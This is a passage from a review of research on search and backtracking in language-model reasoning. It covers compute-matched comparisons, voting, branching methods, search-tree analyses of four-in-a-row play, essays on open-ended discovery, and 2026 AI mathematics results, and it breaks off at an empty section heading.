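When judging accuracy is below about 68%, the search does worse than three full attempts, provided that someone can recognize a correct final answer. Language models have often been about this accurate when judging their own work. The example also favors search by assuming that a step that looks right cannot lead to a dead end and that each retry is independent, although models often repeat their mistakes.

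### Backtracking against sampling in two games

In *Stream of Search*, a model trained on searches beat one trained on clean solutions, but the second model had only one try at each problem. Qin and colleagues repeated the comparison with equal computation. They trained small models from scratch, with 17 million parameters for Countdown and 38 million for Sudoku. The backtracking model learned from written records of depth-first searches, including the dead ends, while the direct-solution model learned only from the correct paths in those searches.

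Each model attempted 200 new problems. For each problem, the backtracking model wrote one chain of up to 4,096 tokens. The direct-solution model generated as many independent answers as the same computation allowed, and a problem counted as solved if any of them was right.

| | Countdown | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions in a solution | 3 | 50–60 |
| Problems solved by the search that produced the training text | 57% | 98% |
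| Better method at equal cost | Independent answers | Backtracking |
| Effect of larger models | Only the direct-solution model improves | Both improve |

Qin and colleagues found that backtracking lost at Countdown partly because the model had learned one particular way of searching, along with its faults. On problems where the depth-first program visited many dead ends, the backtracking model tended to do so too. Of the problems the direct-solution model could solve, it solved most within ten attempts. Training a backtracking model on 32 different search strategies helped, but that model still did not beat the direct-solution model.

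Second, the backtracking model wrote out work it could have done within its forward passes. Another version, trained on records that skipped the last step of each line, had to look one step ahead without writing that step out. It solved 124 of the 200 problems, compared with 102 for the original, and roughly matched the direct-solution model.

Solution length seems to explain much of the difference between the games. Starting over takes little compute in Countdown, where a solution has three steps, but a single wrong digit can ruin a Sudoku grid with 50 empty cells. To test this, Qin and colleagues joined two Countdown problems into one, which doubled the depth without creating too many possible paths. The direct-solution model's lead shrank, and disappeared at some budgets. When they filled in ten more cells of each Sudoku, the 38-million-parameter backtracking model's lead shrank too. Results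 for a 17-million-parameter Sudoku model were unclear.

Reinforcement learning, tried only on Countdown, changed the ranking. The backtracking model's score rose from 51% to nearly 70%, well above the 57% of the search it had learned from, and it visited different dead ends from that search. After the same training, the direct-solution model solved 82 problems on its first try, all of which it could already solve before the training when given up to 64 tries. Its answers also became so similar that sampling more of them helped much less. Other researchers have found the same loss of variety in larger models.

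Sampling also needed a perfect checker that took almost no compute to beat backtracking at Countdown. When majority voting replaced the checker, the direct-solution model did about as well as with a single try. Before reinforcement learning, that model solved fewer than 82 problems with a single try, while the backtracking model solved 102. Backtracking would therefore probably have won on a similar task without a checker.

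### Voting over short answers and long chains

*DeepSeek-R1* supports the use of long chains of reasoning with results from much larger models. The table gives percent accuracy on AIME 2024, which has 30 problems, so each problem is worth 3.3 percentage points. The distilled models learned from R1's written reasoning.

| Model | One answer | Majority of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 13.4 |
| R1 distilled, 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9 | 52.7 |
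| R1 distilled, 7 billion | 55.5 | 83.3 |
| R1 distilled, 32 billion | 72.6 | 83.3 |
| R1 | 79.8 | 86.7 |

Voting barely helped GPT-4o because its wrong answers usually outnumbered its right ones. DeepSeek also compared the two models on 366 problems from other 2024 competitions. GPT-4o solved 24.7% with an average of 711 tokens, and R1 solved 61.8% with an average of 8,793. Voting over sixteen GPT-4o answers used about 11,400 tokens, more than R1's single chain, and hardly raised GPT-4o's score.

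The researchers attribute the gap to independent answers being unable to build on each other. But R1 and GPT-4o differ in much more than answer length. R1 had extensive reinforcement learning on mathematics, and the models come from different companies. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same base model as R1 but does not write long chains of reasoning, scored 39.2% on AIME, so much of the gap may have other causes.

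Long chains and voting also work well together. At least one of R1's 64 answers was right for 90% of the problems, and voting picked the right one for nearly all of those. With 64 votes, the distilled 7-billion-parameter model scored slightly higher than one chain from R1. But R1 uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token, so if the chains are equally long, the small model's 64 votes take about twelve times as much computation as R1's single chain.

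*Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) offers a cleaner comparison, using two versions of Qwen3-30B with the same architecture, one trained to reason at length and one not. On MBPP+, a version of MBPP with extra tests, eight attempts without reasoning came within 0.2 points of one attempt with it and used less than half the time and energy. On HumanEval+, one reasoning attempt was 1.3 points more accurate and faster. With 50 attempts each, the reasoning version led by 12 points on the harder LiveCodeBench, but across the tests it took about 6.5 times as long. Long reasoning seems to be worth the time and energy mainly on problems that the version without it rarely solves.

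### Dividing a budget between methods

Snell and colleagues published an influential comparison of these methods in August 2024, a month before the first reasoning model appeared. They found that the best use of extra computation depends on how hard a problem is for the model. Having the model revise one answer worked well on easy problems. Harder ones called for more independent attempts or a search guided by step scores, and nothing helped much on the hardest. By choosing the method according to difficulty, they could match best-of-N with about a quarter of the computation. With large budgets, a guided search could fall behind best-of-N because it found solutions that the scorer overrated. (ReSCALE later fixed a different cause of such declines.)

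In *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared four methods on mathematics problems, using a trained model to score steps. Monte Carlo tree search was the most accurate with a generous budget, ahead of beam search, best-of-N and majority voting. Under a tight time limit, best-of-N did best because it is simple and fast. Time limits matter in practice because, as Li notes, tree search is often 10 to 20 times slower than simpler ways of prompting a model repeatedly.

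Another way to use the same computation is to run a larger model. In the programming tests of Chen, Wang and colleagues, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 86.0% on HumanEval+ when the scorer chose among eight answers, while a 32-billion-parameter model scored 82.9% with one answer. But on LiveCodeBench the larger model did better, scoring 25.8% against 22.6%. Eight answers from the small model take about 1.75 times as much computation as one from the large model, before counting the scorer.

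### Branching from a failed attempt

Aichberger and colleagues' method, DART, goes back to a failed attempt and changes one step. A program splits the attempt into steps and gives step $j$ the score

$$u_j = -\frac{1}{j}\sum_i \log p_i,$$

where the $p_i$ are the probabilities the model gave to the tokens in that step. The score is high for steps about which the model was unsure, and dividing by $j$ favors early ones. If the log probabilities add up to −6, for example, the score is 3 for a second step but only 1 for a sixth.

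The program then shows the model the chosen step and prompts it for a fundamentally different one, and the model finishes the solution from there. On test problems that had both successful and failed alternatives, this ranking reached a successful one after about four tries on average, while picking steps at random took nearly seven.

The main test used 6,200 mathematics problems that Llama-3.1-8B had failed on its first attempt. With about eight further attempts per problem, DART solved 2,971 and independent sampling solved 2,168. DART solved 37% more problems but used an estimated 39% more computation, so the computation per solved problem was almost identical. DART would probably keep some of its lead at equal computation, because each extra independent attempt solves fewer new problems than the last.

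DART also gives the model the correct answer when asking for a different step, with an instruction not to reveal it. This suits DART's purpose of collecting worked solutions for training, but a person with a new question has no answer to supply, so the 37% is a poor guide to search at the time of answering. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, DART recovered 170 failed problems. Without the answer in the prompt, it recovered 155 or 158, depending on whether the model first wrote down a strategy. Resampling the same steps recovered 148, so asking for a different step helps, but much less than the 37% implies.

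*Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026) describes a method that does not need to know the correct answer. The model writes one chain, a program picks points where new chains branch off, and the answers go to a vote. This was about as accurate as voting over chains written from scratch, but used 7–30% fewer tokens and took 38–57% less time to run. Branching later often worked much better than branching early, whereas DART favors early branching. The two methods have different aims, since DART is meant to escape from a known failure, while Fork-Think may start from a chain that is already mostly right.

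### One long run or ten short ones

Most of these experiments used small or old models. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, tested six models that Anthropic and OpenAI released between May 2025 and March 2026. It compared using a fixed number of tokens for one long run with splitting them across ten runs a tenth as long. The scores below are averages over the six models.

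| Test | Total tokens | One run | Ten runs | Budget at which ten runs overtake one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 10 million | 50.1% | 78.4% | 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 5 million | 41.7% | 60.6% | 219,000 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 10 million | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 10 million | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |
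| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 30 million | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |

Ten runs helped most on questions that a model can answer without tools. On the other three tests, a model writes programs, runs them and builds on the results, so a short run may end before it makes useful progress. On those tests, ten runs took the lead only near the largest budgets.

The long run was a kind of search, because the model could submit up to 999 answers and was prompted after each one to refine it or try something quite different. Yet on HealthBench, FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro, at least 92% of unsuccessful runs ended because the model kept giving essentially the same answer, not because it ran out of tokens. A fresh start can help a model stuck in this way.

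Telling the model whether each answer was right also helped. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions raised the score by 25.2 points with this feedback and by 9.3 points without it.

On all five tests, newer models gained less from splitting the budget across several runs. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did better with one long run. The trend is plausible, since a model that can notice and abandon its own mistakes has less need to start over. But the evidence comes from only six models, and the FrontierMath set had only twelve problems.

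The scores for ten runs are also realistic only if someone can pick out a correct answer whenever there is one. The scores for one run have a similar limitation because they count any correct submission. McFadyen and colleagues mention a small pilot in which a language model chose among the answers and recovered much of the difference on some tests. Choosing well is harder for medical questions, where the gain from ten runs is largest, than for software with tests.

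### Threads that exchange messages

Some researchers train models to split their reasoning into parallel threads that share results. The aim is to keep the speed of independent attempts while letting the model learn from its failures, as it can in a single chain.

*Message Passing Enables Efficient Reasoning* (2026) describes one such procedure. The model begins with a single thread and can write three kinds of command. "Spawn" starts new threads, each with its own prompt, "send" puts a message in another thread's inbox, and "receive" pauses a thread until the messages it needs arrive. An ordinary program carries out the commands and runs every thread that is not waiting. To make 10 from 2, 3 and 5, one thread could start with 2 × 5 and another with 2 + 3, and each would send its result to the thread that started it.

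*Parason* (2026) distinguishes subtask parallelism, in which threads work on different parts of a problem, from trial parallelism, in which they try different solutions. Subtask parallelism saves time, but only trial parallelism is search, because it compares alternatives. *Second Thought* (2026) points out that in either case the model has to wait for the slowest branch before it can combine the results.

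Combining attempts can work better than majority voting. *SPIRAL* (2026) tests a method where a model repeatedly reads several of its own attempts and writes improved ones. At fixed token limits, lengthening a single chain could stop helping, while voting and combining kept improving results, and combining gained more from additional attempts. A model trained for this method did no better than an ordinary reasoning model under majority voting, but much better when it could combine its attempts. A model's skill at solving problems alone therefore doesn't fully predict how well it will use parallel attempts.

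Parallel attempts can also let a cheaper model compete with a more expensive one. In *KARL* (2026), the data company Databricks describes its model for answering questions from company documents and other collections. Databricks reports that three parallel runs of this model beat Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ten matched Claude Opus 4.6, in both cases at a lower cost. Databricks chose the tests and built one of them from its own internal notes.

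Companies have sold similar modes since at least 2025 but have published little about how they work. Google described Gemini 2.5 Deep Think as generating many ideas at once, considering them together, and revising or combining them before it answers. OpenAI attributed some of GPT-5 Pro's performance to parallel computation while answering. Anthropic said that for some of Claude 4's benchmark scores, it sampled several attempts, discarded programs that failed visible tests, and used an internal scoring model to choose among the rest.

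These descriptions do not give the number of threads a typical question uses, or how much of the gain comes from choosing well among them. Outsiders cannot easily find out, because the companies hide the models' full reasoning. For closed models, *Parason* had to rely on summaries. Customers can compare prices and scores, but they cannot tell whether a parallel mode does better than a single chain that uses the same number of tokens.

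## Do models act on the alternatives they write down?

A chain of thought can list five options, follow each for several steps and still have no effect on the answer. The model may have settled on an option before it wrote anything, or relied on its first impression of each one. Accuracy alone can't show how the model chose, because a model can choose well for reasons that never appear in its text. Researchers have to identify the alternatives in the text and then test whether the choice depends on them.

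### Search trees from a board game

The most direct test is *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, in which Chen and colleagues had models play four-in-a-row. Van Opheusden and colleagues had used the same game to study human planning. Four-in-a-row is less common online than chess, so models are less likely to be playing from memory.

Chen and colleagues had 27 models play each other, four games per pair. Some companies release only summaries of their models' reasoning, so the analysis covers the 14 models whose full reasoning was available. Those models wrote 9,696 chains of thought.

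GPT-5 turned each chain into a tree. Suppose a model writes that it could play at (2,4), that the opponent might answer at (1,3) or (2,2), and that it could instead play at (0,3). The tree has two first moves, one with two replies and one with none. A person also drew trees by hand for 140 of the chains. GPT-5's tree was identical in 75% of these cases, and the rest typically differed by a single move.

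The trees were wide and shallow. The 140 hand-drawn trees contained 800 candidate first moves but only 186 replies by the opponent, so the model wrote down no reply to at least three quarters of the candidates. Across the 14 models, the average maximum depth was 1.78 moves, counting each player's move separately.

The estimate of 4 to 6 moves for people isn't directly comparable to the models' depth, which counts only what they wrote. A model may look ahead without writing anything, so the real gap could be smaller.

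Models with larger trees won more games. When Chen and colleagues predicted win rates from breadth and depth together, breadth was a clear predictor (p = 0.0025) and depth was not (p = 0.82). But they compared only 14 models, and those that searched more widely also tended to search more deeply, so this is weak evidence that depth is useless.

### Predicting the move from the tree

Chen and colleagues then compared rules for predicting a model's move from its tree. All the rules use a score $h(s)$ for each position $s$, based on each player's twos, threes and fours in a row and on how close the pieces are to the center. The researchers fitted its weights separately for each language model.

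The myopic rule values a first move by the position right after it, $V(s) = h(s)$, and ignores everything deeper. The full-tree rule scores only the positions where the model stopped looking ahead, then works back up:

$$V(s) = \begin{cases} h(s) & \text{if the tree stops at } s \\ \max_{s'} V(s') & \text{if the model moves next} \\ \min_{s'} V(s') & \text{if the opponent moves next.} \end{cases}$$

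Here $s'$ is any position the tree shows one move after $s$. The minimum appears because the opponent will pick the move that is worst for the model. Under both rules, the probability of a move is proportional to $e^{V}$.

The rules disagree on a tree like this one:

| First move | Score right after it | Scores after the opponent's replies | Myopic value | Full-tree value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 3 or −4 | 5 | −4 |
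| B | 2 | 2 or 1 | 2 | 1 |

Move A looks better than move B until the opponent finds the right reply. The myopic rule predicts A with 95% probability, and the full-tree rule predicts B with over 99% probability.

The myopic rule fitted better for all 13 models with enough usable trees. On turns where only one of the two rules predicted the actual move, the myopic rule was right 1,236 times and the full-tree rule 512 times. Earlier research found that the full-tree rule fitted human players better.

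A third rule mixes the two, giving weight $1-\gamma$ to a position's own score and $\gamma$ to the value from deeper in the tree. In the example, the prediction switches from A to B when $\gamma$ passes 0.375. The best-fitting $\gamma$ was close to zero for every model. When the researchers repeated the analysis with a more general way of scoring positions, $\gamma$ was still zero for ten models, but 0.21 and 0.23 for two others and 0.44 for GPT-OSS-120B at medium effort. So at least one model may have given deeper positions some real weight.

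The comparison also seems to favor the myopic rule. If a model rejects a move after writing that the opponent would then win at (2,6), the myopic rule can predict that rejection without looking deeper, because $h$ already counts the opponent's three in a row. In the fitted rules, the models that won most gave the most weight to the opponent's threats.

Uneven trees cause another problem, because a position usually looks worse for a player once the opponent has replied. The full-tree rule therefore tends to give lower scores to the moves that a model examined most closely, which may well include the one it chooses. The fitted weights can only partly correct for this.

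### Deleting parts of the reasoning

Predicting a choice from a text doesn't show that the text caused the choice. For three of the models, Chen and colleagues deleted parts of the reasoning, gave the rest back to the model as its own, and had it name a move without further reasoning. They always removed the paragraphs announcing the final decision, so that the model couldn't just repeat it. The table shows how often the move changed, as a range over the three models.

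| Also deleted | From the chosen move's branch | From the largest rejected branch |
|---|---|---|
| The whole branch | 32.0–60.2% | 0.0–1.2% |
| The branch, except paragraphs that mention only first moves | 2.5–4.5% | 0.0–2.1% |
| The same, but also keeping paragraphs that mention only the opponent's replies | 2.1–3.7% | 0.0–1.7% |

Removing only the final decision changed at most 2.1% of moves. So the discussion of the chosen move clearly affects which move the model plays, but the look-ahead within it has little effect. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models write out deep look-ahead but fail to act on it.

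That conclusion is stronger than the experiment supports. A paragraph that mentions only a first move may contain a judgment, such as that (2,4) looks strong. If the model reached this judgment by looking ahead, restoring the paragraph also restores the result of the look-ahead. The experiment shows that the model no longer needs the deeper analysis once the rest is written. Researchers could test whether the deeper analysis shaped the rest by deleting that analysis and having the model rewrite everything after it.

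The figures for rejected branches are also consistent with the models having compared their options, since deleting a rejected option wouldn't change which one was best. More surprisingly, the models picked the same move 40–68% of the time even after all discussion of it was deleted, so in those cases the board and the remaining text were enough to lead them to it.

Ignoring distant positions may also be sensible. Chen and colleagues suggest that a model may track the board less reliably with each imagined move, so acting on distant positions could do more harm than good.

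### Signs of real search in the same games

A model's move was easier to predict by knowing which first moves it had written down in its tree than by scoring every legal move. The difference was largest for models that considered only a few first moves.

GPT-OSS-120B played at two effort settings with the same parameters, which allows a cleaner comparison than the one between different models. At high effort, it wrote larger trees and won more often. Chen and colleagues treat this as causal evidence that search improves play. The result shows that more written reasoning helped, but the high setting also gave the model more room to read the board and check for threats, so the larger trees may not explain all of the improvement.

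Comparing many first moves by their immediate results is still a search, though a shallow one. People also look only about one step ahead in an unfamiliar game.

### Restarts, repeats and new attempts

In mathematics, models often return to the whole problem when they reconsider. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) examines 400 of R1's chains of thought and finds that R1 regularly restates the problem, works through it at length to a first answer, and then reconsiders that answer in a series of mostly shorter cycles.

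One problem was to count the ways to seat eight people at a round table if three of them must sit together. R1 treated the three as a block and got 720, which is correct. It then fixed one person's seat and got 240, compared the two answers, came back to 240 in its thirteenth cycle, dropped another idea in its eighteenth, and got 480 in its twentieth. R1 did compare alternatives here, but most of them were new attempts at the whole problem or repeats of old ones, and few branched off from a step partway through. The study likens the cycles to majority voting with the attempts made one after another.

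Restarts are even clearer in other models. Xiang and colleagues compared several on one math problem. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking tended to attempt a full solution and try a different one if that failed. In their example, it solved the problem and then solved it again from scratch. OpenAI's o1 jumped back to earlier points more abruptly, as a tree search would.

When reasoning models reconsider an answer, they usually keep it. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, collected 3,427 chains of thought from each of eight reasoning models and marked every place where a model arrived at a candidate answer. In over 90% of cases, the next candidate matched the one before it. Changes from a wrong answer to a right one usually made up less than 2% of cases. The text after the first candidate made up 17–48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

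This method can't detect when a model abandons a bad approach before reaching any answer, and much of the useful searching might happen then. On harder problems, the first candidate answer came later and the models reconsidered less afterward. Kang and colleagues also trained two models on chains with either one or six candidate answers. The chains with six raised final accuracy by about 4 points, nearly all of it from better first answers.

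Sometimes the answer seems to be fixed from the start. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) tests this by making models answer at successive points in their reasoning. On about half of the multiple-choice questions, the answer never changed from the one the model gave with no reasoning.

Models visibly search much more when they can easily tell that an attempt has failed. *ReJump* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) turned chains of thought into trees for the Game of 24 and a set of mathematics problems. In the Game of 24, R1 was no more likely to get any one attempt right than DeepSeek-V3, a model without R1's reasoning training. R1 solved more puzzles because it made more attempts and varied them more.

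Zeng and colleagues measured variety by counting the links in the tree between consecutive attempts. In a three-step puzzle, two complete attempts are 2 links apart if they differ only in the last step, 4 if they share only the first, and 6 if they share nothing. QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, averaged about 4, so it did not start over each time.

Variety was also associated with success. When a program drew three answers from QwQ-32B and kept the one with the longest average jumps, accuracy was 82%, compared with 76% for majority voting. The reasoning models also wasted effort, sometimes reworking a line they had already tried.

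Written alternatives seem to matter more in the game of 24 than in four-in-a-row. This may be because simple arithmetic is enough to tell that an attempt at 24 has failed, while a four-in-a-row position takes judgment to evaluate. Nobody has run the deletion experiment on the game of 24, though.

### Wandering and systematic search

Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025), in *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers*, argue that such searches are too disorganized to work on large problems. They set three conditions for a systematic search: every step must be allowed by the rules (validity), the search must reach at least one solution (effectiveness), and every state it visits must be needed to find a solution or rule out a dead end (necessity). In the puzzle of making 10 from 2, 3 and 5, using the 5 twice would be invalid, giving up after 2 × 5 and 2 × 3 would be ineffective, and trying 2 ×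 5 a second time would be unnecessary.

Their main argument concerns a tree with two branches at every point, a depth of $d$, and $m$ solutions among the endpoints. A systematic searcher always finds one if it has enough time. A wanderer sometimes overlooks a branch and never comes back to it. If it keeps the branch it needs with probability $q$ at each level, its chance of success is

$$p = 1 - \left(1 - q^{\,d-1}\right)^m.$$

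With $q = 0.9$, this gives:

| Depth | One solution | Ten solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66% | over 99.9% |
| 10 | 39% | 99% |
| 20 | 14% | 77% |
| 50 | 0.6% | 6% |

The column for ten solutions is worrying because a wanderer looks almost perfect on shallow problems but fails on deep ones. A benchmark of only shallow problems would not reveal this weakness.

The formula is rough. It treats the ten solutions as independent, although solutions in a tree share branches. If the searcher didn't need half of the branches it overlooked, the chance of keeping the right one at each level is 95%, and success at depth 20 with one solution rises from 14% to 38%, but it still declines exponentially with depth.

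A more serious objection is that systematic search also fails on large problems. A tree of depth 50 has about $10^{15}$ endpoints, far too many to visit. Any practical search deliberately skips nearly all of them, and whether it skips the right ones depends on how well the model judges its options, which the argument does not cover.

Lu and colleagues tested six models, including R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, on listing every distinct ordering of a list with repeated items. For example, the list 1, 1, 2 has three orderings: 112, 121 and 211. As the number of orderings grew, every model eventually missed some, and the smaller models' performance declined sooner.

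They also collected examples of other failures. While looking for 24 from 12, 13, 2 and 8, one model kept returning to 12 + 13 − 8 + 2 = 19 before it found 8 × (13 − 12 + 2). Another alternated between two attempts about ninety times until it ran out of tokens. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried many combinations in one game but recalled only a few when prompted to summarize them, so a model can lose track of alternatives it has already explored.

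These are good examples of poor record-keeping, but the researchers made the models write their steps in a fixed notation, which may have caused some of the errors. The task also requires listing every ordering, whereas most problems need only one good solution.

### Combining elements

Some searches have no single goal. In the video game Little Alchemy 2, a player starts with water, fire, earth and air and combines two elements at a time to discover new ones. There are 720 elements, and only about 1.3% of the possible pairs produce anything. In *Large Language Models Think Too Fast to Explore Effectively*, Pan, Xie and Wilson (2025) gave models 500 tries each and compared their results with records from 29,493 human players.

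| Player | Elements discovered, on average |
|---|---|
| o1 | 177 |
| People | 42 |
| GPT-4o | 35 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 25 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 9 |

A good player considers what each new element could later be used to make. "Human" leads to 83 further elements and "alien" to only one, so making a human first is far more useful. Pan and colleagues estimated how much each player's choices depended on these future possibilities and how much on trying elements the player had seldom used. The models without reasoning training mostly tried seldom-used elements. o1's choices depended on future possibilities even more than people's did.

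Prompting GPT-4o to reason step by step, reflect and avoid repeats raised its total to 43, but the gain was not statistically significant. Recipes for the game are easy to find online, so o1 may have memorized some of them.

The title's claim about thinking too fast comes from the larger Llama model. Its internal numbers were most closely related to its choice in the first layer, but weren't most closely related to an element's future possibilities until the 72nd. Pan and colleagues infer that the model decides before it considers those possibilities. The evidence is only suggestive, because a signal that predicts a choice early may not cause it. The model also wrote no reasoning before its choices, so the finding doesn't apply to models that do.

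R1 performed about as well as people, and its reasoning could be read. On its 200th try, it went through dozens of ideas, listing pairs that had already failed and several uses for "continent". It then combined city and water to try to make a port or a harbor, but the pair produced nothing. In this single example, Pan and colleagues found that only the last passage of the reasoning explained the choice. The earlier passages had still ruled out many pairs, which is part of the purpose of a search.

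### Newer models

The 14 models in the four-in-a-row analysis date from 2025 or earlier, and those in the wandering and element-combining studies are also older than the best models of late 2026. More recent tests suggest that the newest models choose much better. *GENSTRAT* (2026) tests models on betting games in which a program can calculate how good each decision is. For 99.1% of GPT-6 Astra's decisions, no other choice had a better expected result, and the figure was at least 98.6% even in the hardest third of the games.

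The leading models differed most in hard games where the best action depends on how later events turn out, so taking the future into account probably contributes to their results. Reasoning about the opponent did not yet improve their results. These scores measure the quality of the decisions, and a model could get the same score with or without writing out alternatives.

*Capable yet Parsimonious* (Luo, Ren and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning on competition mathematics went about as deep as other recent models' but branched much less. The model may choose a good approach sooner, or it may compare approaches without writing them down. If strong models keep writing down fewer alternatives, trees built from their written reasoning will reveal less about how they choose.

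## Does it carry over to research and other open-ended work?

Most of the tests so far used problems with a known answer, or a program that could check one. Researchers often have neither when they think of a question, choose an approach and decide whether a result is worth reporting, and it can take years to find out if they chose well. Two essays from 2025 gave reasons to doubt that language models could do this kind of work, and both cited a missing form of search.

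### Gwern's daydreaming loop

In *LLM Daydreaming* (2025), the essayist Gwern Branwen took up the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's question of why no model had made a major breakthrough, even though tens of millions of people had used chatbots seriously since late 2022. Gwern suggested two reasons. A model's parameters stay fixed while people use it, so it cannot learn from its own thoughts, much like a person with amnesia. A model also works only when someone prompts it, whereas people's minds keep making connections while they rest.

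Gwern therefore proposed a loop that would run in the background. A program picks two random items from a store of facts and prompts a model to look for a non-obvious connection between them, such as a shared structure or a contradiction. A critic model scores the result from 1 to 10 for novelty, coherence and usefulness. The program adds the best ideas to the store, where it can later pair them with other items. Pairs may be enough, because an idea that needs three facts can form in two stages.

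Unlike tree search, this loop doesn't need a question to start from. Gwern thinks the most valuable connections may be ones nobody would know to ask about. But nearly all pairs of facts are useless. A store of $n$ facts has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, or about 50 million for 10,000 facts, and every idea the program adds creates 10,000 more pairs. Gwern guesses that the loop might make a model up to twenty times as expensive to run. Few users would pay that, but a company might if it could train cheaper models on the results.

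The critic is the weak point. Gwern assumes that recognizing a good idea is easier than having one, as laughing at a pun is easier than making it. But if one pair in 10,000 yields a good idea and the critic is right 99% of the time, the critic would pass about a hundred bad ideas for each good one. The bad ideas would then go into the store and lead to more bad ideas. Gwern sees this danger, calls the process "dangerously self-adversarial", and wonders whether ideas would need outside review. The essay gives sample prompts for the loop but no results from running it.

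### Lunt's deep and shallow thinking

Taylor Lunt argues more broadly that language models have no good way to discover new insights while they work. Lunt calls the computation-heavy exploration that produces new insights "deep thinking", and the use of existing insights "shallow thinking", even when it takes many careful steps. AlphaGo Zero, a successor of AlphaGo that learned Go only from games against itself, did its deep thinking in training, which Lunt estimates took 10 to 100 billion times as much computation as playing one game. On this view, a language model is like AlphaGo Zero after training, because it applies what it has already learned.

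Lunt accepts that, in theory, a model could use chain of thought to play games against itself in writing and note what it learned. In replies to readers of an earlier post, *Why the Architecture of LLMs Makes Them Bad at Deep Thinking*, Lunt also grants that nearly any architecture would be sufficient at a large enough scale. The claim is therefore about how much computing power is needed. Lunt guessed that GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025, had less than a millionth of the necessary amount, and expected the gap to take more than ten years to close.

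Lunt's reasoning depends on most valuable problems taking a number of steps that grows exponentially with their size. That describes the worst cases of a general problem, and a particular case may be much easier. In Lunt's own example, chess, there are at least $10^{120}$ possible games, but leaving out obvious blunders reduces the number to about $10^{40}$. A language model learns many such shortcuts from its training text, and finding out how far they extend requires experiments.

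Lunt did propose an experiment. A program would invent a random game with $2^n$ possible states, in which two players take turns choosing between two moves. The model would have to decide whether the first player can force a win within a set number of turns. Knowledge of chess or Go would not help. Lunt did not run the test, considering it obvious that language models would fail.

### Open problems solved in 2026

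In mathematics, the breakthroughs whose absence had puzzled Gwern soon came. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a set of points can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) in August. In October, its models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus, which implies two other central conjectures in analysis. OpenAI also published a computer-checked version of the proof.

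Also in October, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced 372 results at once from an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examined this release. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 open problems, so it made substantial progress on roughly 9% of them. Of the 372 results, 63% were full solutions and another 27% proved special cases. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, which a program can sometimes find by trying many cases.

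Each result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues estimate this very roughly at 1 to 20 million tokens, or $100 to $1,000. If the failed attempts cost as much as the successful ones, OpenAI spent about eleven times that per result. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), the company said that a single agent with a single prompt had produced almost all of the results. A month earlier, OpenAI had used 10,000 agents for 88 hours on one famous problem, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026).

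So a large team of agents is not always necessary. A few million tokens are also enough for one agent to do a lot of trial and error, but OpenAI has disclosed very little about how the model used them. It published prompts and compressed summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of the 372 results, and Leech and colleagues object to its calling the summaries "reasoning traces". OpenAI had also released "reasoning walkthroughs" with its August results.

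A summary can mention a failed approach, but readers can't tell from it how many approaches the model tried or how early it dropped each one. For the other 362 results, OpenAI published neither a prompt nor a summary. The proofs are therefore excellent evidence that AI can find long arguments that people had missed for decades, but they are weak evidence about whether it does so by comparing alternatives.

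They also don't resolve part of Gwern's doubt. OpenAI gave the model the problems, whereas Gwern wanted a system that would come up with ideas nobody had asked for.

### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind has explained much more about AlphaEvolve, a system that improves computer programs. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues described it in *AlphaEvolve* (2025). A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a second program that scores any version. AlphaEvolve then repeats a cycle:

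1. It picks an earlier version from a database and puts it into a prompt, along with other good versions and their scores.
2. A Gemini model proposes changes to the code.
3. The scoring program runs the new version, often starting with quick tests that eliminate hopeless ones.
4. The database stores versions that do well. It also keeps several separate populations and some unusual versions, so that one early success does not crowd out everything else.

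One task was to multiply two 4-by-4 tables of numbers, called matrices, with as few multiplications as possible. The method taught in school takes 64. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8. Splitting each 4-by-4 matrix into four 2-by-2 blocks, then using his method both on the grid of blocks and to multiply the blocks themselves, takes 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve improved a program that searches for ways to multiply matrices, and that program found a method that takes 48 and works for complex numbers.

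On a set of more than 50 open mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%. Novikov and colleagues also found that a version that always started from the original program did worse than the full system, which built on earlier successes, so the accumulated improvements mattered.

AlphaEvolve clearly searches over alternatives, but most of the search happens outside the model. Gemini proposes changes, and ordinary programs handle nearly all the evaluation and storage. To use it, someone must be able to write a program that scores the results.

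### Agents that get stuck on one idea

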